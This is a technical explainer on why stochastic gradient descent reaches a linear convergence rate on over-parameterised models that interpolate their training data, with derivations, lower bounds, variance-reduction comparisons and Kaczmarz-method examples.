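# Why stochastic gradient descent trains over-parameterised networks at a linear rate when its worst case on convex problems is slow

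## The slow theoretical rate and the fast observed rate

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in one variant or another, trains most neural networks. It starts from some setting of the network's weights, picks one training example or a small batch at random, computes which small change to the weights would reduce the error on those examples, makes that change, and repeats. It descends from a root-finding procedure that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. Optimisation theorists have since shown that SGD can be slow even on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. It may need a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε to bring the error down to ε.

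*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that SGD trains sufficiently wide deep networks to error ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), which is a linear rate, even though the training objective is not convex. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song expected optimisation experts to doubt this, so they pointed out that SGD also converges at a linear rate on a strongly convex function that is a sum of terms with a common minimiser. This is only an analogy, because a network's objective is not strongly convex. The proof relies on separate estimates for wide networks close to their random initial weights.

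In *The Power of Interpolation*, Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) observed that most analyses gave SGD a far slower rate than gradient descent on the full data set, while in practice SGD with small batches reached a given accuracy with much less computation. They put the advantage at a factor of a thousand or more in realistic settings. Their explanation was that modern models have enough parameters to fit the training data almost perfectly, and that people train them until they do. They traced the mathematics behind this to the Kaczmarz method of 1937 for solving linear equations, and credited the first proof for general convex losses to a 2011 paper by Eric Moulines and Francis Bach. They considered the link to over-parameterised learning new.

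### The objective and the algorithm

Let w be the vector of all the weights, and let there be n training examples. The component loss f_i(w) measures how badly the model with weights w does on example i. For regression with squared loss it is half the squared difference between the model's output and the label. The training objective is the average of the component losses:

F(w) = (1/n) · [f_1(w) + … + f_n(w)]

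Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the summed loss instead of the average. Dividing by n rescales ε and the step size but does not change the dependence on log(1/ε).

Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of F, so each step requires the gradients of all n component losses. SGD draws one index i uniformly at random and uses that gradient alone:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇f_i(w_t)

Here η is the step size, which machine-learning practitioners usually call the learning rate. With a mini-batch of size b, SGD draws b indices and averages their gradients. In either version, the step equals the full-gradient step on average, because the mean of the ∇f_i is ∇F. Any single step may differ from the full-gradient step, and this difference is the sampling noise. Most SGD theory concerns how this noise affects the error once the weights are near a minimum.

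### Convexity, smoothness and the condition number

A function F is convex if, for any two weight vectors w and v and any t between 0 and 1,

F(tw + (1−t)v) ≤ tF(w) + (1−t)F(v).

In a picture, the straight line joining two points of the graph never passes below the graph. For a differentiable function this is the same as requiring that every tangent plane lie on or under the graph:

F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩

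A convex function is at its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. But it can also be nearly flat away from the minimum, and there the gradient gives an algorithm little information about where the minimum is.

Strong convexity rules out the flat stretches. F is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if

F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖².

If a function is strongly convex with parameter μ, then at any point w, a parabolic bowl of curvature μ touches the graph and lies on or below it everywhere else. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser, so this assumption doesn't suit over-parameterised models, whose losses usually have many.

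Smoothness limits curvature from the other side. The component loss f_i is smooth with constant β if its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights move:

‖∇f_i(v) − ∇f_i(w)‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖

The graph then stays underneath a parabolic bowl of curvature β that touches it at w. The constant β determines how far one can step before the gradient at the starting point becomes misleading, so convergence theorems usually limit the step size to some fraction of 1/β. The average F has its own smoothness constant, β̄, which is never larger than β and may be much smaller.

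The condition number κ = β/μ compares the two bowls, and κ̄ = β̄/μ does the same for F. A value near 1 means a round bowl, and a large value means a long, narrow valley. For example, F(w) = ½(100w₁² + w₂²) has μ = 1, β̄ = 100 and κ̄ = 100. Gradient descent with η = 1/100 brings w₁ to zero in one step but shrinks w₂ by only 1% per step. A larger step would shrink w₂ faster, but above η = 2/100, w₁ overshoots by more each time and diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the step size, which slows progress in the flat direction.

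### Linear and sublinear rates

An algorithm converges at a linear rate if its error e_t shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, so that e_{t+1} ≤ c·e_t for some c below 1. The error falls exponentially, and the rate is called linear because the logarithm of the error follows a straight line. In the valley above, c is 0.99 for the distance to the minimum, so reaching a fraction ε of the starting distance takes about 100·log(1/ε) steps, where log is the natural logarithm. A sublinear rate is anything slower, typically an error that falls like 1/T or 1/√T after T steps. At these rates, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε and 1/ε² steps, respectively.

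*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2024) collects the standard guarantees for smooth losses. For SGD it gives a step count of order 1/ε² when the component losses are convex, and of order 1/ε, up to a logarithm, when F is also strongly convex. Full gradient descent on a smooth and strongly convex F needs about κ̄·log(1/ε) steps. The table sets the condition number to 100 and every other constant to one.

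| Target error ε | 1/ε² (SGD, convex) | 1/ε (SGD, strongly convex) | 100·log(1/ε) (linear rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 million | 10,000 | 921 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,382 |

At a thousand steps a second, the three counts in the bottom row take about 32 years, 17 minutes and 1.4 seconds. In the top row, the 1/ε count is the smallest of the three, and the linear count drops below it only once ε is less than roughly 0.0015. After that, each further hundredfold reduction in ε adds 461 steps to the linear count and multiplies the 1/ε count by a hundred.

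The table shows the shape of the growth, but its numbers are not exact, because the real bounds also depend on the distance from the starting point to the minimum, the smoothness constant and the size of the noise. The bounds also apply to different quantities. The convex bound is on the value of F at an average of all the weights visited, while the strongly convex bound is on the squared distance from the final weights to the minimiser.

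SGD is useful despite its slow rate because each step takes little computation. With a million training examples, gradient descent computes a million component gradients per step, so its 921 steps to reach an error of 10⁻⁴ require nearly a billion of them. SGD at the 1/ε rate requires ten thousand. Gradient descent would need fewer only at errors below about 10⁻⁹. Weissmann's *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) makes a related point about the error on the whole population from which the examples come: SGD needs slightly less computation once one counts the data that gradient descent needs to approximate that population. The traditional case for SGD was therefore that it does much less computation per step, though it takes many more steps. If the result of Allen-Zhu and colleagues holds for the networks people actually train, SGD would need a number of steps that grows only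 as log(1/ε), while still doing little computation in each.

### Over-parameterised models and interpolation

A model is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit all of its training data, which usually means many more parameters than examples. The losses f_i satisfy interpolation when a single setting of the weights, w*, minimises all of them at once. If the loss is squared loss and the model can fit each example on its own, then the model with weights w* reproduces every training label exactly.

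Suppose a linear regression model has three weights, one per input feature, and its loss on example i is f_i(w) = ½(⟨x_i, w⟩ − y_i)². The weight vectors that fit example i exactly form a plane in three-dimensional space. With two examples there are two planes, and unless they are parallel they meet in a line. Every point on that line minimises both component losses, so interpolation holds. With four examples there are four planes, which in general have no point in common. At the minimiser of the average loss F, the gradients of the component losses then average to zero but are not all zero, so SGD, which uses one of them at a time, keeps moving off the minimum after reaching it.

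The Kaczmarz method fits the same picture. It is SGD with step size 1/‖x_i‖², so a step on example i lands exactly on that example's plane. When the planes share a point, moving from one plane to the next brings the weights steadily closer to that point.

Having many parameters does not guarantee interpolation, because two identical inputs with different labels give parallel planes, which never meet however many weights are added. This is why Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that any two training inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Interpolation is also possible with few parameters. If the labels of a thousand examples follow an exact linear rule in three features, the thousand planes all pass through one point. If the inputs also vary in all three directions, F is strongly convex, which is the situation the 2018 remark describes.

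The remark does not fit the over-parameterised case, with two examples and three weights, as well. Moving along the line where the planes meet changes no prediction, so F is flat in that direction and cannot be strongly convex. Garrigos and Gower note that a least-squares objective is strongly convex only if every change of the weights alters some prediction, which is impossible with more weights than examples. The flat direction is harmless here because each gradient ∇f_i is a multiple of x_i, so SGD never moves along it, and F curves upward in the directions where SGD does move. But even the simplest over-parameterised model needs an argument that goes beyond strong convexity, and a neural network has no fixed flat directions that can be ignored in this way.

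### What needs explaining

The amount by which the component gradients disagree at the minimum has a standard measure, the noise at the minimiser:

σ*² = (1/n) · [‖∇f_1(w*)‖² + … + ‖∇f_n(w*)‖²]

For convex component losses, σ*² is zero exactly when interpolation holds. In *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026), the error bound for SGD with a constant step size on a strongly convex objective becomes geometric (that is, linear) when σ*² is zero. This claim covers only optimisation on the training data. The passage leaves open how the model's error on the wider population compares with that of an algorithm that sees a fresh example at every step.

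Since σ*² is zero, the gradient noise vanishes at w*, but SGD does not reach w* in finite time. Everywhere else the component gradients differ, so SGD steps in partly wrong directions. We still have to explain why the noise dies out as SGD approaches w*, and why it does so quickly enough that the step size can stay constant.

A shared minimiser is not enough by itself for a linear rate, either. For smooth convex losses without strong convexity, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) gives a near-optimal guarantee of about 1/T + σ*/√T after T steps. A shared minimiser makes σ* zero, which leaves 1/T. This is faster than 1/√T but still sublinear. Reaching error ε in about log(1/ε) steps also requires some form of curvature, and a deep network's objective lacks the textbook kind because it is not convex. With ReLU activations, which output zero for negative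 inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, its gradient can also jump, so it is not smooth in the sense above. Explaining why such a function can still behave like a strongly convex one during training is the harder of the two problems, and the answer depends heavily on the network's width.

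## Why SGD is slow on convex problems in the worst case

Both slow rates, 1/T and 1/√T, come out of a short calculation about a single step of SGD. Let w* be a minimiser of F, and follow the squared distance from the weights to w*. Substituting the update w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇f_i(w_t) and multiplying out the square gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨∇f_i(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ + η²‖∇f_i(w_t)‖²

The middle term measures progress towards w*. On average over the random choice of i, ∇f_i(w_t) equals ∇F(w_t), and convexity guarantees that the step −η∇F(w_t) points at least partly towards w*. The last term always adds to the distance. At w*, the progress term averages to zero and the last term averages to η²σ*², because σ*² is the average squared norm of the component gradients at w*. So if SGD lands on w*, its next step moves it an average squared distance of η²σ*² away. Running SGD for longer does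 not make this term smaller.

### Linear progress down to a floor

Away from w*, the last term also contains the ordinary gradient, which shrinks as the loss falls. Garrigos and Gower separate the two parts by writing ∇f_i(w_t) as ∇f_i(w*) plus the change in the gradient between w* and w_t. If every f_i is convex and smooth with constant β, the average squared change is at most 2β(F(w_t) − F(w*)). Since ‖a + b‖² is at most 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², the average of ‖∇f_i(w_t)‖² is at most 4β(F(w_t) − F(w*)) + 2σ*².

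Now suppose that F is also strongly convex with constant μ. Strong convexity makes the progress term larger the further w_t is from w*, and the three pieces combine into

E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η(1 − 2ηβ)(F(w_t) − F(w*)) + 2η²σ*²

where E is the average over the random draw. When η is at most 1/(2β), the term with F only helps, so the proof can drop it. What remains is a contraction by the factor 1 − ημ and a fixed amount of new noise. Noise from earlier steps shrinks by the same factor at each later step, so the contributions form a geometric series, and after T steps

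E‖w_T − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^T ‖w_0 − w*‖² + 2ησ*²/μ

The first part falls at a linear rate. The second part is a floor proportional to the step size. It disappears only if σ*² is zero, which for convex losses means that they all share a minimiser.

### An example with two losses

For one weight w and two component losses, f_1(w) = ½(w − 1)² and f_2(w) = ½(w + 1)², the average loss is ½w² + ½, which has its minimum at w = 0. The component gradients at the minimum are −1 and +1, so σ*² = 1, even though μ, β and β̄ are all 1 and the condition number is 1, the best possible value.

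Let z_t be +1 if SGD draws f_1 at step t and −1 if it draws f_2. The gradient is w_t − z_t, so the update is

w_{t+1} = (1 − η)w_t + ηz_t

The draws are independent and average to zero, so the mean of w² obeys E[w_{t+1}²] = (1 − η)²E[w_t²] + η². This recursion settles where v = (1 − η)²v + η², which gives

v = η²/(1 − (1 − η)²) = η/(2 − η)

At η = 0.1, the mean squared distance from the minimum is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.23. The general bound puts this floor at 0.2, which is about four times too large here, but it has the right dependence on η.

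Starting from w_0 = 10, the mean of w² is 100. It falls to about 1.5 after 20 steps and 0.055 after 50, then settles at about 0.053, where it remains even after a million steps. The weight keeps fluctuating around 0 without converging. Cutting η to 0.01 lowers the settled variance to about 0.005, but SGD then takes roughly ten times as many steps to reach it.

### Shrinking the step size

To reach a squared distance of ε with a constant step, one has to choose η small enough that the floor lies below ε. Garrigos and Gower split the error in half. Setting η = εμ/(4σ*²) puts the floor at ε/2, and the linear part then reaches ε/2 after about

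(4σ*²/(μ²ε)) · log(2‖w_0 − w*‖²/ε)

steps, provided that ε is small enough for this η to be below 1/(2β). The logarithm from the linear rate is still present. But each step now shrinks the error only by a fraction proportional to ε, and this puts 1/ε in front of the logarithm.

A step size that decreases during the run removes the logarithm, and it needs no target ε in advance. Robbins and Monro already used decreasing steps. Weissmann proves the 1/T rate by induction for gradients whose variance has the same bound at every w, and the same induction works on the recursion above. Let e_t be the mean squared distance after t steps, and take η_t = 2/(μ(t + s)) with s = 4κ, so that the first step is exactly 1/(2β). Then

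e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2/(t + s)) e_t + (8σ*²/μ²)/(t + s)²

Suppose e_t ≤ γ/(t + s) for some γ that is at least 8σ*²/μ². This holds at t = 0 if γ is also at least s·e_0. In the next step, the contraction removes 2γ/(t + s)² from the bound and the noise adds back at most γ/(t + s)², so e_{t+1} ≤ γ/(t + s + 1). By induction, the error falls like 1/T.

If the step sizes shrink much faster than 1/t, their sum is finite and SGD may stop before it reaches the minimum. If they shrink more slowly, the noise also dies out more slowly. *Variance-Reduced Methods for Machine Learning* (Gower, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) identifies the practical difficulty with decreasing step sizes as stopping too early or wasting computation by stopping too late.

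Without strong convexity there is no contraction, because F may be almost flat and the distance to w* may hardly shrink. The progress term then controls only the loss. With η at most 1/(4β), the one-step inequality becomes

η(F(w_t) − F(w*)) ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² + 2η²σ*²

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last. Dividing by ηT bounds the average loss, and by convexity the loss at the average of the weights is no larger:

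E[F(w̄_T) − F(w*)] ≤ ‖w_0 − w*‖²/(ηT) + 2ησ*²

Increasing the step size η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two balance when η is proportional to 1/√T, which makes both of order 1/√T. Garrigos and Gower show that a step size decreasing like 1/√t achieves the same rate up to a factor of log T, without fixing T beforehand.

### Why no better use of the same gradients helps

SGD discards each gradient after one use, but a method that remembered them could hardly do better in the two-loss example. Minimising F here means estimating the mean of z, and with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, w_t is exactly the average of the first t draws of z, with variance 1/t. An average of T draws with variance 1 has a typical error of 1/√T, so placing w within a distance ε of the mean takes about 1/ε² draws. The strongly convex bounds are stated in squared distance, and by that measure the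 number of draws is about one over the error. Weissmann treats the general case, f(w) = ½‖w − z‖² with a random vector z, and finds that steps proportional to 1/t^ν leave a squared error of order at least 1/t^ν. At ν = 1 this matches the upper bound.

The argument that covers every method treats each draw as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose the probability of drawing f_1 is unknown but is either ½ + δ or ½ − δ. The minimiser is 2δ in the first case and −2δ in the second. Each gradient w − z reveals only the outcome of one toss. After T tosses, the bias produces an expected surplus of 2δT heads or tails, while chance alone produces a surplus of about √T. Detecting the bias therefore takes roughly 1/(4δ²) tosses, or 2,500 when δ = 0.01.

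Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, make this exact. Any rule that guesses the coin from T tosses errs with probability at least 1 − √(8Tδ²) on one of the two coins, so being wrong at most a third of the time requires T ≥ 1/(18δ²). A method that minimises F well provides such a rule, since the sign of its final w is a guess. What a wrong guess costs depends on the shape of the losses:

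- With the quadratic losses, a w on the wrong side of 0 has an excess loss of at least 2δ². An average excess loss of ε = 2δ²/3 therefore implies a wrong guess at most a third of the time, and substituting for δ gives T ≥ 1/(27ε).
- With the losses |w − 1| and |w + 1| on the interval from −1 to 1, the average is 1 − 2δw or 1 + 2δw, and a wrong guess costs at least 2δ. The same steps with ε = 2δ/3 give T ≥ 2/(81ε²), or about 1/(41ε²).

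The same coin produces both slow rates. The absolute losses are straight lines between −1 and 1, so assuming smoothness would not improve these rates.

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin founded this kind of analysis in a 1983 book. They studied methods that learn about F by querying an *oracle* at one point at a time. In the stochastic case, the oracle returns a random value and gradient with the correct averages and bounded noise. They measured difficulty by the number of queries. For convex functions on the unit ball of a norm, with slopes bounded in the dual norm, they proved that the error after T queries is at least of order 1/√T for the hardest function in the class.

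Agarwal and colleagues extended this to any convex domain that contains a cube. If the cube has half-width r in d dimensions and G bounds the size of the gradients, the error is at least of order Gr√(d/T). On the Euclidean unit ball, this lower bound is of order G/√T in every dimension. For strongly convex functions, they proved a lower bound of order 1/T on cubes, valid once T is large enough. SGD matches the first bound up to a constant and the second up to a logarithmic factor, which closely related algorithms remove. Both bounds hold even when the noise comes from coin tosses, and even when each query returns an entire random function instead of a gradient. Seeing all of f_i, including its derivatives, therefore does not help a method that gets a fresh random f_i each time.

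*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran, 2026) gives the current form of these results for gradients with variance σ² and a target ε for the gap in F. The noise adds on the order of σ²/(με) gradients for strongly convex functions and D²σ²/ε² for convex functions on a region of radius D. No method can improve on either by more than a constant factor, but better algorithms can reduce the number of steps needed without noise from κ̄·log(1/ε) for plain SGD to √κ̄·log(1/ε).

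Larger batches don't improve on the bound either, because it applies to the number of gradients computed rather than the number of steps. Averaging b gradients divides the variance by b but multiplies the computation per step by b. Weissmann derives the best schedule for increasing the batch size when the step size is constant and F is strongly convex. With this schedule, the number of steps is only of order log(1/ε), but the total number of component gradients is still of order 1/ε.

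### Full gradients and variance reduction

Gradient descent on the same functions avoids this problem because it steps along ∇F, which is zero at w*, so its steps shrink by themselves and a constant η suffices. With η = 1/β̄, the squared distance falls at least as fast as exp(−T/κ̄) when F is strongly convex, and the loss gap falls like 1/T when F is only convex. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (Galli, Parletta and Paudice, 2026) compares these rates with SGD's 1/T and 1/√T, which are optimal in the classical stochastic setting. In the two-loss example, gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step, using two component gradients. SGD with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on needs 10,000 steps to bring its typical distance down to 0.01.

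This is possible because there are only two losses, so a method can evaluate both. The coin argument assumes a fresh toss at every query, but a training set is more like n coins that have already been tossed, so their average is known exactly after n looks. *Variance-reduced* methods use this to get a linear rate while still computing only one or two component gradients in a typical step.

Gower and colleagues introduce the idea with an impractical method that assumes the gradients ∇f_i(w*) are known. Each step uses ∇f_i(w_t) − ∇f_i(w*). The average is unchanged, because the subtracted terms average to zero, but the noise now vanishes as w_t approaches w*. In the two-loss example, both corrected gradients equal w_t, so SGD becomes gradient descent. Practical methods replace ∇f_i(w*) with an estimate that improves during the run.

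SAG (stochastic average gradient) keeps a table of the most recent gradient for each example. At each step it recomputes one entry and uses the table's average as its update direction. Updating the average takes little compute because only one entry changes. As the iterates approach w*, the entries approach ∇f_i(w*), so their average approaches the true gradient. SAG's direction is biased because most entries are out of date. SAGA removes the bias by taking the new gradient, subtracting the old entry for that example and adding the average of the same kind of table. *SAGA* (2014) puts the variance of SAG's update at 1/n² times that of SAGA, and suggests that SAG's convergence proof is so complicated because of the bias.

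SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient) periodically stores a copy w̃ of the weights and computes the full gradient ∇F(w̃), instead of keeping a table of component gradients. Each step uses ∇f_i(w_t) − ∇f_i(w̃) + ∇F(w̃), which requires computing two component gradients.

| Method | Steps to error ε, F strongly convex | Component gradients per step | Gradients kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
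| Gradient descent | κ̄·log(1/ε) | n | 1 |
| SGD | of order 1/ε | 1 | 1 |
| SAG, SAGA | (κ + n)·log(1/ε) | 1 | n |
| SVRG | (κ + n)·log(1/ε) | 2, plus a full pass now and then | a few |

With a million examples and a million weights, the gradient table that SAG or SAGA stores has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Linear models don't need the full table because each gradient is a multiple of x_i, so one number per example is enough. For other models, SVRG avoids the table but requires extra gradient evaluations, which make it slower than SGD in the important early iterations, according to *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015).

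Whether SAG needs fewer gradients than SGD also depends on n. In the earlier comparison, with a million examples and a target error of 10⁻⁴, gradient descent needed nearly a billion component gradients and SGD needed ten thousand. SAG needs about 9 million if κ is also 100, and it needs fewer than SGD only at errors below about 6·10⁻⁸. Variance reduction therefore avoids the 1/ε rate on a finite training set, but it changes the algorithm, so it cannot explain why plain SGD is fast.

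### What the worst case ranges over

A lower bound of this kind means that, for every method and every T, the function class contains some function on which the method's error is at least the stated amount. The hard function may depend on T. In the coin argument it does, because the bias δ that makes the absolute losses hard after T queries is about 1/√T. If δ is fixed at 0.01, the problem is hard for the first few thousand queries, but after that a method can identify the coin with near certainty.

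Restricting the class of functions can make the worst case easier but never harder. Requiring strong convexity improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T. Agarwal and colleagues study problems whose minimiser has only k non-zero coordinates out of d. The error still falls only like 1/√T, but it grows with k and the logarithm of d rather than in proportion to d. *Minimizing Finite Sums with the Stochastic Average Gradient* (2013) reports a result by Francis Bach and Eric Moulines that a stochastic method can reach 1/T on least-squares problems even without a finite list of examples. None of these results conflicts with the lower bound for all convex functions, because the functions that force that bound lie outside the smaller class.

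In the coin argument, one loss has its minimum at 1 and the other at −1, whether the losses are quadratic or absolute. No single w minimises both, so the component gradients still differ at the minimum of F. If we require all the losses to share a minimiser, as they usually do in over-parameterised models, we exclude these functions, and the lower bounds no longer rule out a linear rate for plain SGD.

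## How a shared minimiser gives SGD a linear rate

With a shared minimiser w*, the noise floor in the strongly convex bound vanishes, leaving only (1 − ημ)^T ‖w_0 − w*‖². This is a linear rate with a constant step size of up to 1/(2β). The proof of that bound is longer than necessary because it also handles noise at w*, which is zero here. A direct proof allows steps twice as long and shows more clearly why the sampling noise fades quickly enough.

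### The proof

The proof needs one fact about a single smooth function. If f_i is smooth with constant β, its graph stays under a bowl of curvature β that touches it at w. A gradient step of size 1/β leads to the bottom of that bowl, which lies ‖∇f_i(w)‖²/(2β) below f_i(w). The loss must fall by at least as much:

f_i(w − ∇f_i(w)/β) ≤ f_i(w) − ‖∇f_i(w)‖²/(2β)

The left side is at least min f_i, so

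‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2β(f_i(w) − min f_i)

If a loss f_i has smoothness constant L_i, then ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2L_i(f_i(w) − min f_i), so it can be steep only where it is well above its minimum. For the squared loss ½(⟨x_i, w⟩ − y_i)², L_i = ‖x_i‖² and the two sides are equal.

This is where interpolation enters. If w* minimises every component loss, then min f_i = f_i(w*) for each i, and averaging over i gives

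E‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2β(F(w) − F(w*))

The left side is at least the variance of the sampled gradient, so the gap between F and its minimum bounds the noise. When the gap falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the typical size of the noise falls by a factor of 10. Without a shared minimiser, the right side would contain F(w) minus the average of the separate minima, which stays positive even at w*. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt, 2019) calls an inequality of this form the weak growth condition and derives the same rate from it.

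Averaging the one-step expansion of the squared distance over the random draw gives

E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ + η²E‖∇f_i(w_t)‖²

Strong convexity puts the inner product at no less than F(w_t) − F(w*) + (μ/2)‖w_t − w*‖². Substituting this and the bound on the noise gives

E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η(1 − ηβ)(F(w_t) − F(w*))

For any η up to 1/β the last term only helps, so the proof can drop it. At η = 1/β the result is

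E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ (1 − μ/β)‖w_t − w*‖²

and after T steps the expected squared distance is at most (1 − μ/β)^T times its starting value. SGD therefore reaches a squared distance of ε within κ·log(‖w_0 − w*‖²/ε) steps. The loss follows at the same rate, because F(w_T) − F(w*) is at most (β̄/2)‖w_T − w*‖².

The step size can stay constant because progress and noise shrink together. Apart from the contraction, each step's progress lowers the expected squared distance to w* by 2η times the loss gap, and its noise raises it by at most 2η²β times the same gap. For η ≤ 1/β, progress therefore offsets the noise at every distance from w*. In the previous section's two-loss example, each step added η² of noise however small the gap was, so progress eventually became too small to offset it.

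The proof uses the smoothness of each f_i and the strong convexity of F. It doesn't need the individual f_i to be convex.

Full gradient descent needs about κ̄·log(1/ε) steps, each using n component gradients, while SGD needs κ·log(1/ε) component gradients in total. If the component losses are convex, β is at most nβ̄, because f_i enters the average with weight 1/n and the other losses cannot cancel its curvature. By these bounds, SGD never needs more gradients than gradient descent, and it needs n times fewer when β and β̄ are equal. Variance-reduced methods also lose their advantage, because SGD gets the benefits of variance reduction "for free", as Ma and colleagues describe it. In the earlier comparison, with a million examples, κ = 100 and a target error of 10⁻⁴, SAG needed about 9 million component gradients, while plain SGD with a shared minimiser needs about 921.

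### Two equations that agree

In the previous section, the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)² pulled a single weight in opposite directions. Belkin (2018), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Modern Machine Learning*, contrasts a pair like this with one in which each loss has its own weight, ½(w_1 − 1)² and ½(w_2 + 1)², so the point (1, −1) minimises both. With η = 1, SGD sets w_1 to 1 the first time it draws the first loss and w_2 to −1 the first time it draws the second, and then stops moving. Starting from zero, the expected squared distance from (1, −1) after T steps is 2·2^(−T). Here β = 1 and μ = ½, so the theorem's factor 1 − μ/β = ½ is exact. Ma and colleagues prove that the bound is also exact for any number of perpendicular inputs of equal length, so no better factor holds for all least-squares problems with the same μ and β.

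Most inputs are not perpendicular, so let x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1/√2, 1/√2), two unit vectors 45 degrees apart, with labels y_1 = 1 and y_2 = 0. The losses are ½(⟨x_i, w⟩ − y_i)². The weights that fit the first example form the line w_1 = 1, and those that fit the second form the line w_1 + w_2 = 0. The lines meet at w* = (1, −1). With step size η = 1, each SGD step projects the weights onto the line for the example it drew.

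Suppose SGD starts at (0, 0), which is on the second line, and happens to alternate between the examples:

| Step | Example drawn | Weights | Squared distance to w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (½, −½) | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, −½) | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | (¾, −¾) | 1/8 |

Switching examples halves the squared distance to the shared minimiser, and drawing the same example again leaves it unchanged. Each happens half the time, so each step multiplies the expected squared distance by 0.75.

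The theorem gives a weaker guarantee. The curvature of F is (1 + cos 45°)/2 ≈ 0.854 in its steepest direction and (1 − cos 45°)/2 ≈ 0.146 in its flattest, so β̄ ≈ 0.854 and μ ≈ 0.146. Each f_i has β = 1, so the factor per step is at most 1 − 0.146 ≈ 0.854. After 100 steps, the bound on the expected squared distance is 1.3·10⁻⁷ of its starting value, while the true value is about 3·10⁻¹³. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible error at every step, an error pointing halfway between the two lines. After any step, the weights lie on one of the lines, so this worst case can occur only at the start.

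The angle between the inputs determines how fast SGD converges. At 1 degree, the lines would be almost parallel, so projecting from one to the other would hardly bring the weights closer to the crossing point, and κ would be about 13,000. The rate would still be linear, but SGD would need thousands of steps to halve the error.

### An equation that disagrees

Two lines that are not parallel always meet, so the equations can only be inconsistent if there is a third. Adding an example with x_3 = (0, 1) and y_3 = 0 gives the line w_2 = 0. The three lines form a triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so no point lies on all of them. F has its minimum at (¾, −¼), where the predictions differ from the three labels by ¼, about 0.35 and ¼. The squared gradient norm there, averaged over the three examples, is σ*² = 1/12.

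With η = 1, SGD still projects onto one line after another, but now it does so forever. For unit inputs, the level at which the loss settles has a simple form. If the gap F(w_t) − F(w*) is g, a step changes the expected squared distance by −2η(2 − η)g + η²σ*². The two parts cancel on average when

g = ησ*²/(2(2 − η))

At η = 1 the excess loss is 1/24, which equals the minimum value of F, so the average loss settles at twice its minimum. At η = 0.1 the excess is about 5% of the minimum. Reaching the minimum requires a decreasing step size, which brings back the 1/T rate.

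A small contradiction does little damage. If y_3 were −0.9 instead of 0, the third line would miss the crossing point of the other two by 0.1 instead of 1, and σ*² would be 100 times smaller. SGD would converge at a linear rate until the loss gap came close to a lower floor. This matters because real training never interpolates exactly. Ma and colleagues note that numerical limits prevent it even for linear systems. But the remaining error can be tiny. Belkin reports a training error of about 10⁻²⁷ for a kernel model on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits.

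### From Kaczmarz to over-parameterised models

Kaczmarz's original method makes the same projections but takes the equations in a fixed order, so its rate is hard to express in terms of quantities like κ. In *A Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm with Exponential Convergence* (2009), Thomas Strohmer and Roman Vershynin instead drew each equation at random with probability proportional to ‖x_i‖².

Sampling equation i with probability proportional to ‖x_i‖² makes the proof short. Let d be the current error w_t − w*. Projecting w_t onto the solutions of equation i reduces the squared distance to w* by ⟨x_i, d⟩²/‖x_i‖². The sampling probability cancels the denominator, so the expected reduction is the average of ⟨x_i, d⟩² divided by the average of ‖x_i‖². For least squares, strong convexity with constant μ means that the average of ⟨x_i, d⟩² is at least μ‖d‖². Each step therefore multiplies the squared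 distance by at most 1 − μ/β_avg in expectation, where β_avg is the average of ‖x_i‖². The proof above has the largest ‖x_i‖² in place of β_avg.

If one of a thousand inputs has ‖x_i‖² = 1,000 and the rest have 1, then β is 1,000 and β_avg is about 2, so the guaranteed number of steps falls by a factor of about 500. If all inputs have equal length, the two rules are the same.

The 2011 proof by Moulines and Bach covered general smooth losses, but its bound on the number of steps grew with κ². Deanna Needell, Rachel Ward and Nati Srebro reduced the κ² to κ in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm* (2014) and extended the weighted sampling to general losses. With κ = 100, the change from κ² to κ cuts the bound by a factor of 100.

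The theorem of Ma and colleagues for one example per step is a special case of that 2014 result. They added an analysis of the effect of batch size and the link to over-parameterised learning.

### More weights than examples

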